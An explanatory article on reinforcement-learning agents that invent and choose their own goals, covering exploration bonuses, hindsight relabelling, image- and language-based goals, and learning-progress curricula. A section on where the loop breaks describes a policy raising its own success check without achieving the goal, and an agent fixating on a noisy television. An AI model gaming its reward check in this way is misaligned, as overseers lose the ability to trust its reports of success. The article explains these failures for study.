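# AI agents that invent their own tasks and change their preferences

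## Rewards, goals and preferences in learning agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A learning agent also changes how it acts as it gains experience. People usually decide what such an agent should learn, for example by picking a video game and training the agent on the score. Since the early 1990s, a smaller group of researchers has built agents that decide part of this for themselves. Some invent goals and practise them. Others alter their own rewards, or come to rank outcomes differently with experience. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, and much of the argument about it depends on what people mean by "reward", "goal" and "preference", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech.

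### Reinforcement learning in a small grid

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. For example, the agent might be a robot on a five-by-five grid. It starts in the bottom-left corner. There is a key in the top-left corner, a television in the top-right and a locked door in the bottom-right. The robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. It picks up the key by entering the key's cell, and the door opens only if the robot is carrying the key.

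The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, here the robot's cell and whether it has the key. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *reward* is a number that comes with each step and that the learning algorithm uses to make some behaviour more likely. In the grid it is 1 for the move through the door, which ends the attempt, and 0 for every other move. The states, the actions, the probabilities of passing from one state to another, the starting states and the reward function together form a Markov decision process. The agent ordinarily receives the rewards for its moves but has no access to the function that produces them, as Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents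 that set their own goals.

The algorithm looks beyond the next reward to the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The shortest successful route has twelve moves, four to the key and eight from there to the door, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return from the start is $0.9^{11}$, about 0.31. A robot that takes twenty moves gets about 0.14, so training favours the direct route. Picking up the key earns no reward, but the return still ahead at that moment is $0.9^7$, about 0.48. The expected return from a state is called its *value*, and it can be high even when the state itself gives no reward.

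### Exploration bonuses

Until the robot has carried the key to the door once, every reward is 0 and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one move over another. Random moves will soon get the key to the door on a grid of twenty-five cells, but in a larger world they may never do so. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent at one end of a nine-room maze with a single reward at the other end. With that reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any trial.

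A common remedy is an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for each novel or surprising step. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the general form:

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$$

The environment supplies the extrinsic reward, $e_t$ (the 1 for the door). The agent computes an intrinsic reward, $i_t$, from its own experience, and $\beta$ is the weight on $i_t$.

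The simplest bonus counts visits. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the robot has taken action $a$ in state $s$, the bonus is

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}}$$

so it falls to a half by a count of four and to a tenth by a count of a hundred. The square root has a statistical reason: uncertainty about what an action does shrinks at about that rate as observations accumulate. In worlds small enough for a table of counts, a bonus of this kind strikes a near-optimal balance between exploring and collecting known rewards, according to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

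Counting breaks down when the state is a camera image, because almost no image ever recurs exactly. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They train a model that assigns each image a probability $\rho$, and they ask what probability $\rho'$ it would assign after seeing that image once more. They then solve for the count that would explain the change:

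$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing an image once more raises the model's probability for it from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9. A smaller rise would mean the image was already more familiar. The researchers tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with such rare rewards that most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to travel reliably through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

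The other common bonus is prediction error. The agent trains a model $f$ to predict what it will observe next, and the bonus is the size of the model's mistake:

$$i_t = \lVert f(s_t,a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ condenses the next observation into a shorter list of features. Burda and colleagues ran agents on this bonus alone, with no extrinsic reward, in 54 environments. The better of their two main versions collected more game score than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a long rally leaves an irregular and so unpredictable pattern of bricks, while losing restores the full wall that the agent has seen many times. The agent kept the ball in play because losing was predictable. An observer could easily have credited it with the goal of winning. In games where the score had little to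 do with novelty, such agents sometimes did worse than random play.

### The noisy television

When the television in the grid is on and the robot is in its cell, the screen shows 200 pixels, each black or white at random. Every other cell shows a fixed pattern. The robot's model soon learns the fixed patterns, and the prediction-error bonus for them falls towards zero. The best possible prediction for the television is an even grey, which is wrong by 0.5 on every pixel, so the bonus stays at $200 \times 0.5^2 = 50$ per step. Even with $\beta$ as small as 0.01, a robot that stays in that corner earns 0.5 per step, a discounted total of 5. The door can never bring more than 1, so a well-trained robot will stay with the television.

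This is the noisy-television problem, and better prediction does not solve it. Burda and colleagues observe that when the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, an agent with a perfect model still earns an expected reward equal to the entropy (the average unpredictability) of the event, so it seeks out whatever is most random. A poor model or a partly hidden state can have the same effect in a world with no true randomness. They tested for the problem by adding a television to their maze, along with an action that changed its channel. Curious agents had usually learned to reach the goal before the television was added, but they learned drastically more slowly with it there, though some still reached the goal after long training.

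One proposed defence was to compute prediction error only on features the agent can affect, which should exclude a television playing by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails when the agent has a remote control, because the agent's own actions then produce the noise.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured how noise affected learning under different bonuses in a grid of 30 cells by 30. Half the cells showed fixed patterns of 200 pixels, and half showed fresh noise on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they checked how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half. An agent with the prediction-error bonus had a mean error of 7.11, about the same as guessing uniform grey, so its model had learned almost nothing there. Random movement gave 2.35. A count bonus, which fades with visits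 equally fast in learnable and noisy cells, gave 5.59. A novelty bonus gave 2.22 when based on the agent's position but 6.84 when based on the images, since every noisy image is new. Their own method, which subtracts a learned estimate of how much error will always remain, did best at 1.86. They note that the test favours random movement because the grid has no obstacles, and they have not yet tried the method outside this small grid.

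Even an agent that perfectly maximises an exploration bonus can explore poorly, so the fault does not always lie in training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but then leaves the display dark, or it can keep a display of random digits and colours whose workings it already knows. Over any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the paper's count-based bonus skips the inspection, which is the only informative action. Every policy that maximises a standard surprise reward also skips it, for any discount factor below 1. The example is artificial, and the result does not apply to all rewards. With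 a finite number of possible worlds, an undiscounted reward for total information gained does favour the better explorer.

### What a bonus leaves out

Suppose the noise is gone and the robot collects only the count bonus. It will spread its visits over the grid and may well carry the key through the door along the way, but the formula doesn't single out that event. The bonus assigns a number to each step without specifying an outcome to reach, so no attempt can succeed or fail. A robot that reaches the key's cell by accident gets the same bonus for the same step at the same count as one that can get there from anywhere. Because the bonus for a step shrinks each time the robot repeats it, the robot has a reason to go elsewhere but none to get better at reaching the key.

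Researchers recognised the problem of noise before they had settled terms for goals. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding a controller whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. As the model improved, the reward would disappear and the controller would grow "bored" and move on. In a follow-up, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he noted that such a controller would fixate on inherently unpredictable parts of its environment. He proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead, an idea now known as learning progress. In tests on a world of 100 states, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan published a typology of intrinsic motivations. As Colas and colleagues present it, knowledge-based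 motivations reward an agent according to how its experience compares with what it knows or expects, and competence-based motivations reward it for achieving goals that it has generated itself. Exploration bonuses are knowledge-based. Colas and colleagues proposed the adjective *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents with competence-based motivations. Luc Steels had already used the word in 2004 for a principle of robot design.

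### Task, goal, reward and preference

Colas and colleagues use *task* to mean one complete Markov decision process, so moving a wall in the grid or changing the reward for the door gives the robot a different task.

A *goal* is narrower. It is a specified outcome together with a way of checking whether the agent has reached it, written as the pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$. Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the outcome, such as the coordinates of a cell or the phrase "hold the key", and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it, for instance by returning 1 when the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise. A goal can be as loose as "stand in any corner". One grid with the same walls, moves and key can have many goals, each with its own reward function. In the standard version of the problem, an engineer supplies the goals, and an agent that only switches among them is not autotelic.

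A goal's checking function produces a reward, but some rewards, such as the exploration bonus, do not come from a goal. The reward is part of the training procedure, and a designer can find it in the code.

A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes that guides an agent's choices. If the robot can reach both the door and the television and regularly chooses the door, it prefers the door. An observer can infer this ranking from the robot's choices, but not the exact rewards behind it, because doubling every reward in the grid leaves the best policy unchanged. There is a separate dispute over the reward hypothesis, the claim that a single reward can express every goal and preference. A change in an agent's goal doesn't necessarily mean a change in its preferences. For example, a robot may pursue the key in the morning and the far corner in the afternoon because its program switches goals by the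 clock, which doesn't by itself show that it ranks any outcome differently.

### Final and instrumental preferences

The key shows a further ambiguity, because the robot prefers having it even though the reward for picking it up is 0. After training, the robot goes to the key before doing anything else, and it chooses a cell with the key over an equally distant empty cell. By the definition above, this is a preference for having the key. But the robot goes there only because the route to the door runs through it.

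A preference of this sort is *instrumental*, meaning it is for a means to something else. A *final* preference is for an outcome for its own sake, such as the robot's preference in the grid for getting through the door. If the door is unlocked, the robot no longer needs the key. The direct route from the start takes four moves and has a return of $0.9^3$, about 0.73, against 0.31 for the detour by way of the key. A robot that has learned of the change will ignore the key from then on. It no longer prefers having the key to not having it, but its final preference for getting through the door is unchanged.

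The opposite observation is harder to interpret. Suppose the door is unlocked and the robot still fetches the key. It may have come to value the key for its own sake, as it might if the designer had added a reward for picking it up. Or it may not have discovered that the door is unlocked, or its policy may be slow to retrain and still follow the old route. A single trip to the key is compatible with all of these explanations. A *preference change*, in the strict sense, is a lasting change in final preferences, so a new belief, a new skill, a passing need or a different set of available means does not count.

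## How an agent sets and rewards its own goals

In their survey, Colas and colleagues describe autotelic agents with a single loop, which starts from an empty memory and an untrained policy.

### The loop, step by step

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the current goal as an input alongside the state. From the middle of the grid, it may send the robot left when the goal is the key's cell and right when the goal is the television's corner. One neural network can handle all of these goals, so practice at one can improve performance at another.

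Each pass through the loop runs one attempt, called an *episode*, and then trains on a sample of everything in memory:

1. The agent observes its starting state.
2. It draws a goal $z_g$ from its goal space, using a sampling rule that may depend on the starting state.
3. It acts with the goal-conditioned policy and keeps the same goal until the episode ends.
4. It stores each move in memory as $(s, a, s')$: the state, the action and the state that followed.
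5. It draws a batch of old moves from memory and attaches a goal to each, often a different goal from the one it had at the time. This is hindsight relabelling.
6. It computes a reward for each move with the checking function of the attached goal, $r = R(s, a, s' \mid z_g)$.
7. The learning algorithm updates the policy on these moves and rewards.
8. The agent updates its goal space, its checking function and its sampling rule.

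The memory does not store rewards, because a move's reward depends on the goal. The same step upwards can earn 1 under one goal and 0 under another.

Systems differ most in the last step. In many, the designer fixes the goal space and the checking function, and only the policy changes. The simplest sampling rule gives every goal the same chance of being chosen, while more complex rules favour goals at which the agent is improving.

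### Reusing a failed episode

An untrained agent misses nearly every goal it sets, so most of its rewards are 0 and it has little to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain their remedy with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so the agent can learn from it how to hit that spot.

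Each cell in the grid has coordinates (column, row), and the robot starts in the bottom-left corner at (1,1). In this example, an episode lasts five moves. The robot sets itself the goal of reaching (4,3), but its untrained policy takes it to (3,4). The checking function returns 1 if the robot enters the goal cell and 0 otherwise.

| Move | Reward if the goal is (4,3) | Reward if the goal is (3,4) |
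|---|---|---|
| (1,1) to (2,1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2,1) to (2,2) | 0 | 0 |
| (2,2) to (2,3) | 0 | 0 |
| (2,3) to (3,3) | 0 | 0 |
| (3,3) to (3,4) | 0 | 1 |

Under the original goal, every reward in the episode is zero. With (3,4) as the goal, the return from the start is $0.9^4$, about 0.66, and the route happens to be as short as any. The robot can also relabel earlier moves, using cells it passed through later as the goals, so this one failed episode contains a successful route to each of five cells.

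Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which moves the agent chooses but not their effects. It requires an *off-policy* learning algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. The agent must also be able to identify a goal that a given state satisfies, which is trivial when goals are coordinates and harder when they are sentences.

None of this directly shows the robot how to reach (4,3). If the robot kept a separate table entry for every goal, the success at (3,4) would not help it reach (4,3). But a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar goals, and Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that an agent with such a network can learn to reach a goal it never reached in training.

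"Hindsight Experience Replay" tests relabelling, which treats the outcome an agent reached as if it had been the goal, on a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent must match a random target row. A standard algorithm solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved rows of up to 50 bits, and a 50-bit row has more than $10^{15}$ possible states. The paper argues that an exploration bonus would not have helped, because no agent could visit more than a small fraction of those states.

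They also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to target positions, and relabelling was crucial there too. For lifting, they had to begin half of the training episodes from a recorded state with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some target positions were on the table and others in the air. The researchers chose the space of target positions and the rule for drawing them. More recently, *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) applies relabelling to a learner built from explicit rules.

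### Three ways to write down a goal

The form of a goal largely settles how the agent can check it.

| Form of goal | Example in the grid | Success check |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | The cell (4,3) | Is the robot within a set distance of the target? |
| Point in a learned space | A short numerical code for a camera image of the robot beside the key | How far is the code of the current image from the goal's code? |
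| Sentence | "Hold the key in any corner" | Does a classifier label the current state as fitting the sentence? |

Target states are the easiest to check, but a complete description of a state includes things that the agent cannot control. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a garden. The robot should succeed whatever colour the sky is, and it should not waste time trying to change the colour. The noisy television raises the same difficulty, because a goal that specified all 200 random pixels would be nearly impossible to reach on purpose.

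### Goals drawn from a model of images

A robot that has only a camera could compare its current view with a goal image pixel by pixel. This works badly, since two similar situations can differ in a great many pixels. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, had the agent learn a better space first. Their method, RIG, collects images while the robot moves at random and uses them to train a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder $e$ compresses each image to a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the list. Training also pushes the lists towards a bell-shaped distribution, so that the agent can draw a new list at random and treat it as the code of a plausible image. That code becomes the goal, and the reward is

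$$r = -\lVert e(s) - z_g \rVert$$

which rises towards 0 as the current image comes to resemble the goal.

On a real robot arm, RIG learned to push a puck towards the position shown in a goal image. Over 15 test runs, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from the target, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight replay with pixel distance as the reward. In simulation, two parts of the method seemed to help. The policy learned faster when the reward was distance in the learned space instead of pixel distance, and relabelling worked best when half of the substitute goals came from the image model and half from later states in the same episode. RIG used its imagined goals only for practice, and people chose the goals in the final tests.

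RIG can set goals that are impossible in the current scene. A follow-up paper, *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019), criticises the assumption that the robot can reach every state in its data at any time. For example, if the robot has practised with a red puck and a blue one, the model may produce an image of the red puck when only the blue one is on the table. The follow-up method makes the sampled goal depend on the current scene. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) describes this as a partial fix because the method lacks explicit physical reasoning, and proposes a physics-informed image model. Both methods are meant to make imagined goals more realistic, not to let the agent invent new kinds of goal.

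Another weakness is that a model of past images mostly produces common ones. A robot that has seldom opened a door will seldom set itself the goal of an open door. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, correct for this by giving rare states more weight whenever they retrain the model that produces goals. If $q(s)$ is the probability that the current model gives to a state, the weight is

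$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Suppose the door is closed in 90% of the images and open in 10%, and the model estimates these proportions correctly. With $\alpha = -1$, open doors make up half of the new training data. With the milder $\alpha = -0.5$, they make up a quarter. The robot then practises opening the door more often, which produces more images of open doors for the next round.

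Pong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's goals end up spread evenly over all valid states, even though it starts without a list of those states. One condition is that the agent reaches states at least as varied as its goals, since an agent that ignored its goals and stood still would never supply new camera images. A real robot learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, with no reward designed for opening doors.

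### Goals built from words

An image model can only propose outcomes like those the agent has already seen. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, used sentences to get past this limit. Their agent, IMAGINE, acts in a two-dimensional world where each scene has three objects from 32 types. It can move, grasp objects, and make living things grow by bringing food or water to animals and water to plants.

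A scripted "social partner" watches each episode and at the end describes what the agent achieved, for example "grasp red lion". The agent adds each new sentence to its list of goals. It also trains a classifier on the descriptions, with the partner's sentences for that episode as positive examples and the other known sentences as negative ones. The agent uses the classifier to check whether it has achieved a goal, and the classifier's output is the reward.

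The agent makes new goals by swapping words. If it knows both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Once imagination is turned on, half of the goals the agent pursues are imagined. The partner never describes growing plants, so this goal provides a clean test of imagination. Before the agent began to imagine such goals, it brought plants food and water equally often, as it would for animals. Its classifier, though trained on other goals, rewarded it only for bringing water, and with practice the policy shifted towards bringing water.

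The researchers held back some of the 256 achievable goals and measured success on those. Agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. The content of the imagined goals mattered, since random strings of words brought no significant improvement. Only 45% of the goals that IMAGINE made up were achievable, yet it did about as well as a version whose imagined goals were all achievable and covered the whole test set. A variant with a lower share of achievable goals showed no significant gain over agents that didn't imagine goals.

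### Where the loop breaks

If a designer defines goals as cells of the grid, the robot may learn to reach all 25, but it will never set itself the goal of holding the key. Learned image models loosen this restriction but don't remove it, because their goals stay within the range of outcomes the agent has already encountered, according to the survey by Colas and colleagues. IMAGINE enlarges its goal space during learning, but it can only rearrange words that its partner has used. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) notes that IMAGINE's sentences follow simplified patterns that fall short of real proficiency in language. Other researchers combine known goals with "and", "or" and "not", so the new goals are also built from old ones.

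Some goals are hard to check. For example, an agent cannot tell from a single state whether it has jumped twice. The designer can add a record of earlier events to the state or give the checking function a memory, though the survey found little work on the second approach. Goals written as short programs can also cover sequences of events. Goals about the agent's own knowledge, such as learning enough about knitting to make a pullover, are even harder to check.

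An agent can also invent impossible goals. IMAGINE can produce "grow red lamp", for which a correct classifier will always return 0. The agent can't immediately tell this from a goal that is possible but difficult, so it may keep practising. IMAGINE tried to grow furniture by bringing it supplies, which the researchers compare to a child feeding a doll.

The most serious weakness, in my-own-reward systems of this kind, is a check that gives the wrong answer.

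The policy learns to raise the checking function's output, whether or not it achieves the goal in the world. If RIG's encoder left a small puck out of its code, an image with the arm in the right place and the puck in the wrong one would score as a near-perfect success. Nair and colleagues met milder versions of this problem. As the policy improved, it could reach situations the encoder had never seen, and the codes for these were arbitrary, so the researchers kept retraining the encoder on new images. When they used distances between an ordinary autoencoder's codes as the reward, the policy often learned no meaningful behaviour. They measured the real puck's final distance from its goal by hand, because the robot's own reward could not be used to check its own accuracy.

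### What the designer still supplies

In their survey, Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when the designer provides everything else. A more complete system would also learn how to describe goals, which descriptions are valid, and how to check whether a goal has been reached. Of the 27 systems they classify, 12 take both the descriptions and the checks from the designer. Another 9, including RIG and Skew-Fit, learn the descriptions but use a ready-made check, such as distance to the goal. The other 6, including IMAGINE, learn both.

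Whether an agent counts as autotelic can also depend on which parts an observer includes in the agent. Agent57, a system for playing Atari games, picks a setting before each episode that determines the balance between game score and exploration bonus. Its developers did not describe this as goal-setting. The survey treats the setting as a goal and the component that picks it as part of the agent. Under that interpretation, Agent57 is autotelic.

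Even IMAGINE depends heavily on its designers. They wrote the partner's grammar and the word-swapping rule, and they gave the agent a list of objects with their features instead of a camera image. When the agent announces a goal, the partner makes sure the scene contains the necessary objects. The agent's success also depends on a policy network that processes each object separately before combining the results. When the researchers replaced it with one that took in the whole scene at once, success on the held-back goals fell to 15% with imagination and 17% without it, so imagination no longer helped.

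The partner does not need to be present throughout. Agents that imagined goals and received descriptions in a random 10% of episodes did as well as agents that received descriptions constantly but did not imagine goals. They did significantly better than those agents when the same number of descriptions all came in the first 10% of episodes.

### Text worlds and groups of agents

In a text world, the agent reads a description of its surroundings and types commands. Teodorescu and colleagues argue that this suits autotelic agents because goals and observations are both in words, which makes success easier to check than when a sentence has to match an image. Some text worlds also involve skills that build on one another. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science course, an agent can learn to navigate, then to grow plants, and then to work out the rules of heredity.

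Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and it describes several obstacles. The numbers of possible goals and commands are both enormous, and many goals that make grammatical sense are impossible to achieve. An agent may achieve a complex goal only once, so it has to learn a lot from one example without losing older skills. They suggest using a pretrained language model as a source of common sense. MAGELLAN, a language-model agent from 2025, addresses the problem of choosing among many written goals.

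Agents in a group also have to coordinate, since some goals need two agents at once. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, put two agents in a simulated room with six landmarks. The agents had 6 individual goals, which each required reaching one landmark, and 15 cooperative goals, which each required reaching a pair of landmarks. If both agents draw goals independently and uniformly, they pick the same cooperative goal in about 3% of episodes.

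After training, the researchers gave both agents the same goal and measured their reward. Agents that had chosen goals independently averaged 0.83, and agents that had always trained on a shared goal averaged 0.92. The main problem for the independent agents seems to have been that too many of their practice episodes were impossible. They may also have struggled to tell a bad move from an impossible episode because they could not see each other's goals. When the researchers revealed both goals to both agents, the agents learned to spot impossible combinations but performed about as well as before.

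The researchers then let the agents coordinate without a central controller. Before each episode, a randomly chosen leader draws a goal and sends a message, and the other agent picks its own goal in response. Each agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each pairing of goal and message. The messages mean nothing at first, but the two tables gradually come to agree, and the pair reached 0.91.

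The agents did not always choose the same goal. The designers had set higher rewards for cooperative goals than for individual ones. In a run where this difference was larger, a follower sometimes responded to a leader's individual goal by choosing a cooperative goal that included the same landmark. The leader would go to its landmark anyway, so the follower could visit the other one and collect the higher reward. The agents learned this arrangement through training, but the designers had chosen the 21 goals and the reward for each, and these stayed fixed throughout.

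## Curiosity as a rule for choosing the next goal

An agent with many goals has to decide which one to practise next. If it draws them uniformly, it may spend most of its time on goals it has already mastered or cannot reach. Many autotelic agents therefore favour goals on which their success rate is changing. Exploration bonuses reward single steps, whereas this form of curiosity sets the agent's goal for a whole episode.

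### Learning progress

An agent's *competence* at a goal is the probability that it will succeed if it tries. *Learning progress* is the recent change in that competence. (Schmidhuber's 1991 version measured improvement in the agent's predictions instead.) Ideally, the agent would practise whatever it is about to get better at, but it cannot observe its future competence. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reports that most methods use past change as a stand-in.

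Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, describe a simple way to measure it. The agent uses about one episode in ten to test itself, without the random moves it normally makes to explore, and records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Its estimated competence at goal $g$ is the average of its last $l$ results. Learning progress compares this with the average of the $l$ results before them:

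$$LP_g = \left| C_g^{\text{recent}} - C_g^{\text{earlier}} \right|$$

The agent then draws its next goal with probability

$$p(g) = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{LP_g}{\sum_j LP_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of goals and $\epsilon$ is the share of choices made at random.

Suppose the robot in the grid has three goals and makes 10% of its choices at random. The learning progress for the three goals adds up to 0.21, so the robot chooses the key with probability $0.1/3 + 0.9 \times 0.20/0.21$, or about 0.89.

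| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the neighbouring cell | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 7.6% |
| Go through the door | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 3.3% |
| Hold the key | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 89.0% |

The robot has little room to improve at goals it has mastered and can't improve at impossible ones. Its learning progress is near zero in both cases, so it avoids these goals without anyone having to label them.

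The rule treats impossible goals the same as goals that are too hard for now. The door is too hard for now, since a robot that seldom gets the key will seldom get through. Once the robot can fetch the key reliably, it can learn to get through the door, but its record for the door still shows no progress. It discovers the change only because it picks some goals at random, which leads it to try the door in about one episode in thirty. After a few successes, the learning-progress term leads it to choose the door.

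### Intermediate difficulty and novelty

A simpler rule is to choose goals by the agent's success rate itself, rather than by the change in that rate. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained their agent on goals that it reached between 10% and 90% of the time. Below the lower limit, the agent succeeds too rarely to learn much from its rewards. The upper limit stops it from repeating what it already does well. Any lower limit below 25% and any upper limit above 75% gave essentially the same result.

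Their method, GoalGAN, also produces the goals. After each round of training, it uses these limits to label the goals from that round as suitable or unsuitable. A discriminator network learns to recognise suitable goals, and a generator network learns to produce new ones that the discriminator classifies as suitable. The policy then trains on the new goals and a sample of old ones, to protect against forgetting. As the policy improves, more distant goals become suitable. The researchers tested GoalGAN on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach positions in open space and in a U-shaped maze. They report that it explored more efficiently than SAGG-RIAC, an earlier method based on learning progress.

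In the three-goal example, both rules favour the key. They give different results for a goal such as "finish the episode with the television's top-left pixel white". The robot succeeds half the time whatever it does, so this goal stays at intermediate difficulty forever, while its true learning progress is zero. Florensa and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that if the agent can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. They call this assumption central to their method, because the method keeps training on every goal until the agent reaches it consistently.

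GoalGAN is also limited in worlds that change between episodes. *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) points out that GoalGAN's generator does not take the current scene into account, so a goal from an earlier episode may be impossible or meaningless in the new one. RIG had the same problem when it generated a goal with a red puck that was not on the table.

A novelty rule such as Skew-Fit's favours outcomes that are rare in the agent's experience. In the example, it would favour getting through the door, which the robot manages once in a hundred tries, whether or not practice is helping. Gaven and colleagues consider learning progress more robust than novelty or intermediate difficulty, because it drops goals on which the agent has stopped improving and does not select goals for novelty that the agent cannot control. They base this judgement on a review of earlier work, and the SAGG-RIAC comparison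 shows that a particular learning-progress method can still perform worse than intermediate difficulty.

### Forgotten skills and false progress

CURIOUS, the algorithm from 2018, used learning progress to train a single goal-conditioned policy on several kinds of goal. It controlled a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. The arm could try to reach a point with its gripper, push a cube to a position, lift a cube to a point in the air, or stack one cube on the other. The researchers could also add impossible goals, such as pushing a moving cube that was out of reach. The agent tracked learning progress for each kind of goal and drew the exact target position at random.

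The agent used the same probabilities to choose what to replay from memory. If pushing had a probability of 0.6, the agent drew 60% of each training batch from episodes in which the cube had moved, and relabelled that data with pushing goals. Earlier systems had used learning progress to choose what to attempt, but Colas and colleagues say theirs was the first to use it to choose what to replay.

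The agents concentrated on goals of increasing complexity, in an order that nobody had programmed. They also returned to skills they were losing. They coped better with impossible goals, forgetting and changes to the robot's body than agents that chose goals at random.

The agent returns to skills it has lost because the formula uses the absolute value of the change in success. When the agent uses one network for every goal, learning to stack may make it worse at pushing. If its success at pushing falls from 0.95 to 0.75, learning progress is 0.20, the same as if it had improved by that amount, so the agent goes back to practise pushing. If the formula counted only improvements, the agent would let the skill decay.

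The drawback is that the measure counts a loss of skill as progress, just as it does a gain. Suppose the gripper jams and success at lifting drops from 0.9 to 0. Measured learning progress rises to 0.9, and the agent concentrates on lifting, which it can no longer do, until failures fill both halves of its record. Two skills that interfere with each other might occupy the agent for longer. Each would decline while the agent practised the other, so both could show high learning progress with no overall gain.

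Chance differences between the two halves of a record can also look like progress. With ten tests in each half, a goal whose true success rate stays at 0.5 has an average measured learning progress of about 0.18. The key's real progress is 0.20, so the television-pixel goal would get almost as much practice. The error is much smaller when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, at about 0.02 for a rate of 0.99. Short records therefore make the rule behave more like one that favours intermediate difficulty, which also favours goals that depend on luck. With a hundred tests in each half, the false progress at 0.5 falls to about 0.06, but the agent then needs two hundred tests per goal. That is practical for four kinds of goal but impractical for thousands of separate goals.

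### MAGELLAN and 25,000 written goals

Gaven and colleagues gave a language-model agent 25,000 goals. Testing it ten times on each would have taken 250,000 episodes, half as many as the training run itself. An agent can instead record results only for the goals it practises, but then it has no information about most of them, and learning to grow one plant does not change its estimate of how well it can grow another. Experts can also group similar goals and pool the results, but the estimates then depend on how well the goals are grouped, because pooling hides differences within a group and ignores any skill that carries over between groups.

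Their method, MAGELLAN, trains the agent to predict its own success. It uses two separately trained versions of Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. One version chooses actions. The other reads the goal and the scene, and a small network attached to it outputs a probability of success. After each episode, the agent stores the goal and whether it succeeded, and the predictor trains on a memory of the most recent 5,000 results. If $C_{\theta}$ is the predictor with parameters $\theta$, learning progress is

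$$LP_g = \left| C_{\theta_{\text{now}}}(g) - C_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(g) \right|$$

where the old parameters come from a stored copy about a hundred updates earlier. Both copies can give an answer for a goal that the agent has never tried. Because the language model tends to represent similar goals in similar ways, one success at growing a carrot can raise the prediction for growing a tomato. The share of random choice starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

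The researchers built a text world, Little-Zoo, to test this. A goal combines an instruction with a list of objects in the scene. To grow a lion, for example, the agent has to bring water to a seed, feed the grown plant to a baby cow and then feed the grown cow to the baby lion. This takes at least ten actions, and the agent gets fifteen. If the water is missing, the goal is impossible. The full world has about 20 million goals, of which about 92% are impossible. The researchers reduced that share to 80% in the training sample because random exploration would otherwise have taken too long to find anything learnable. In that sample, 16% of goals involved only grasping an object, and about 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

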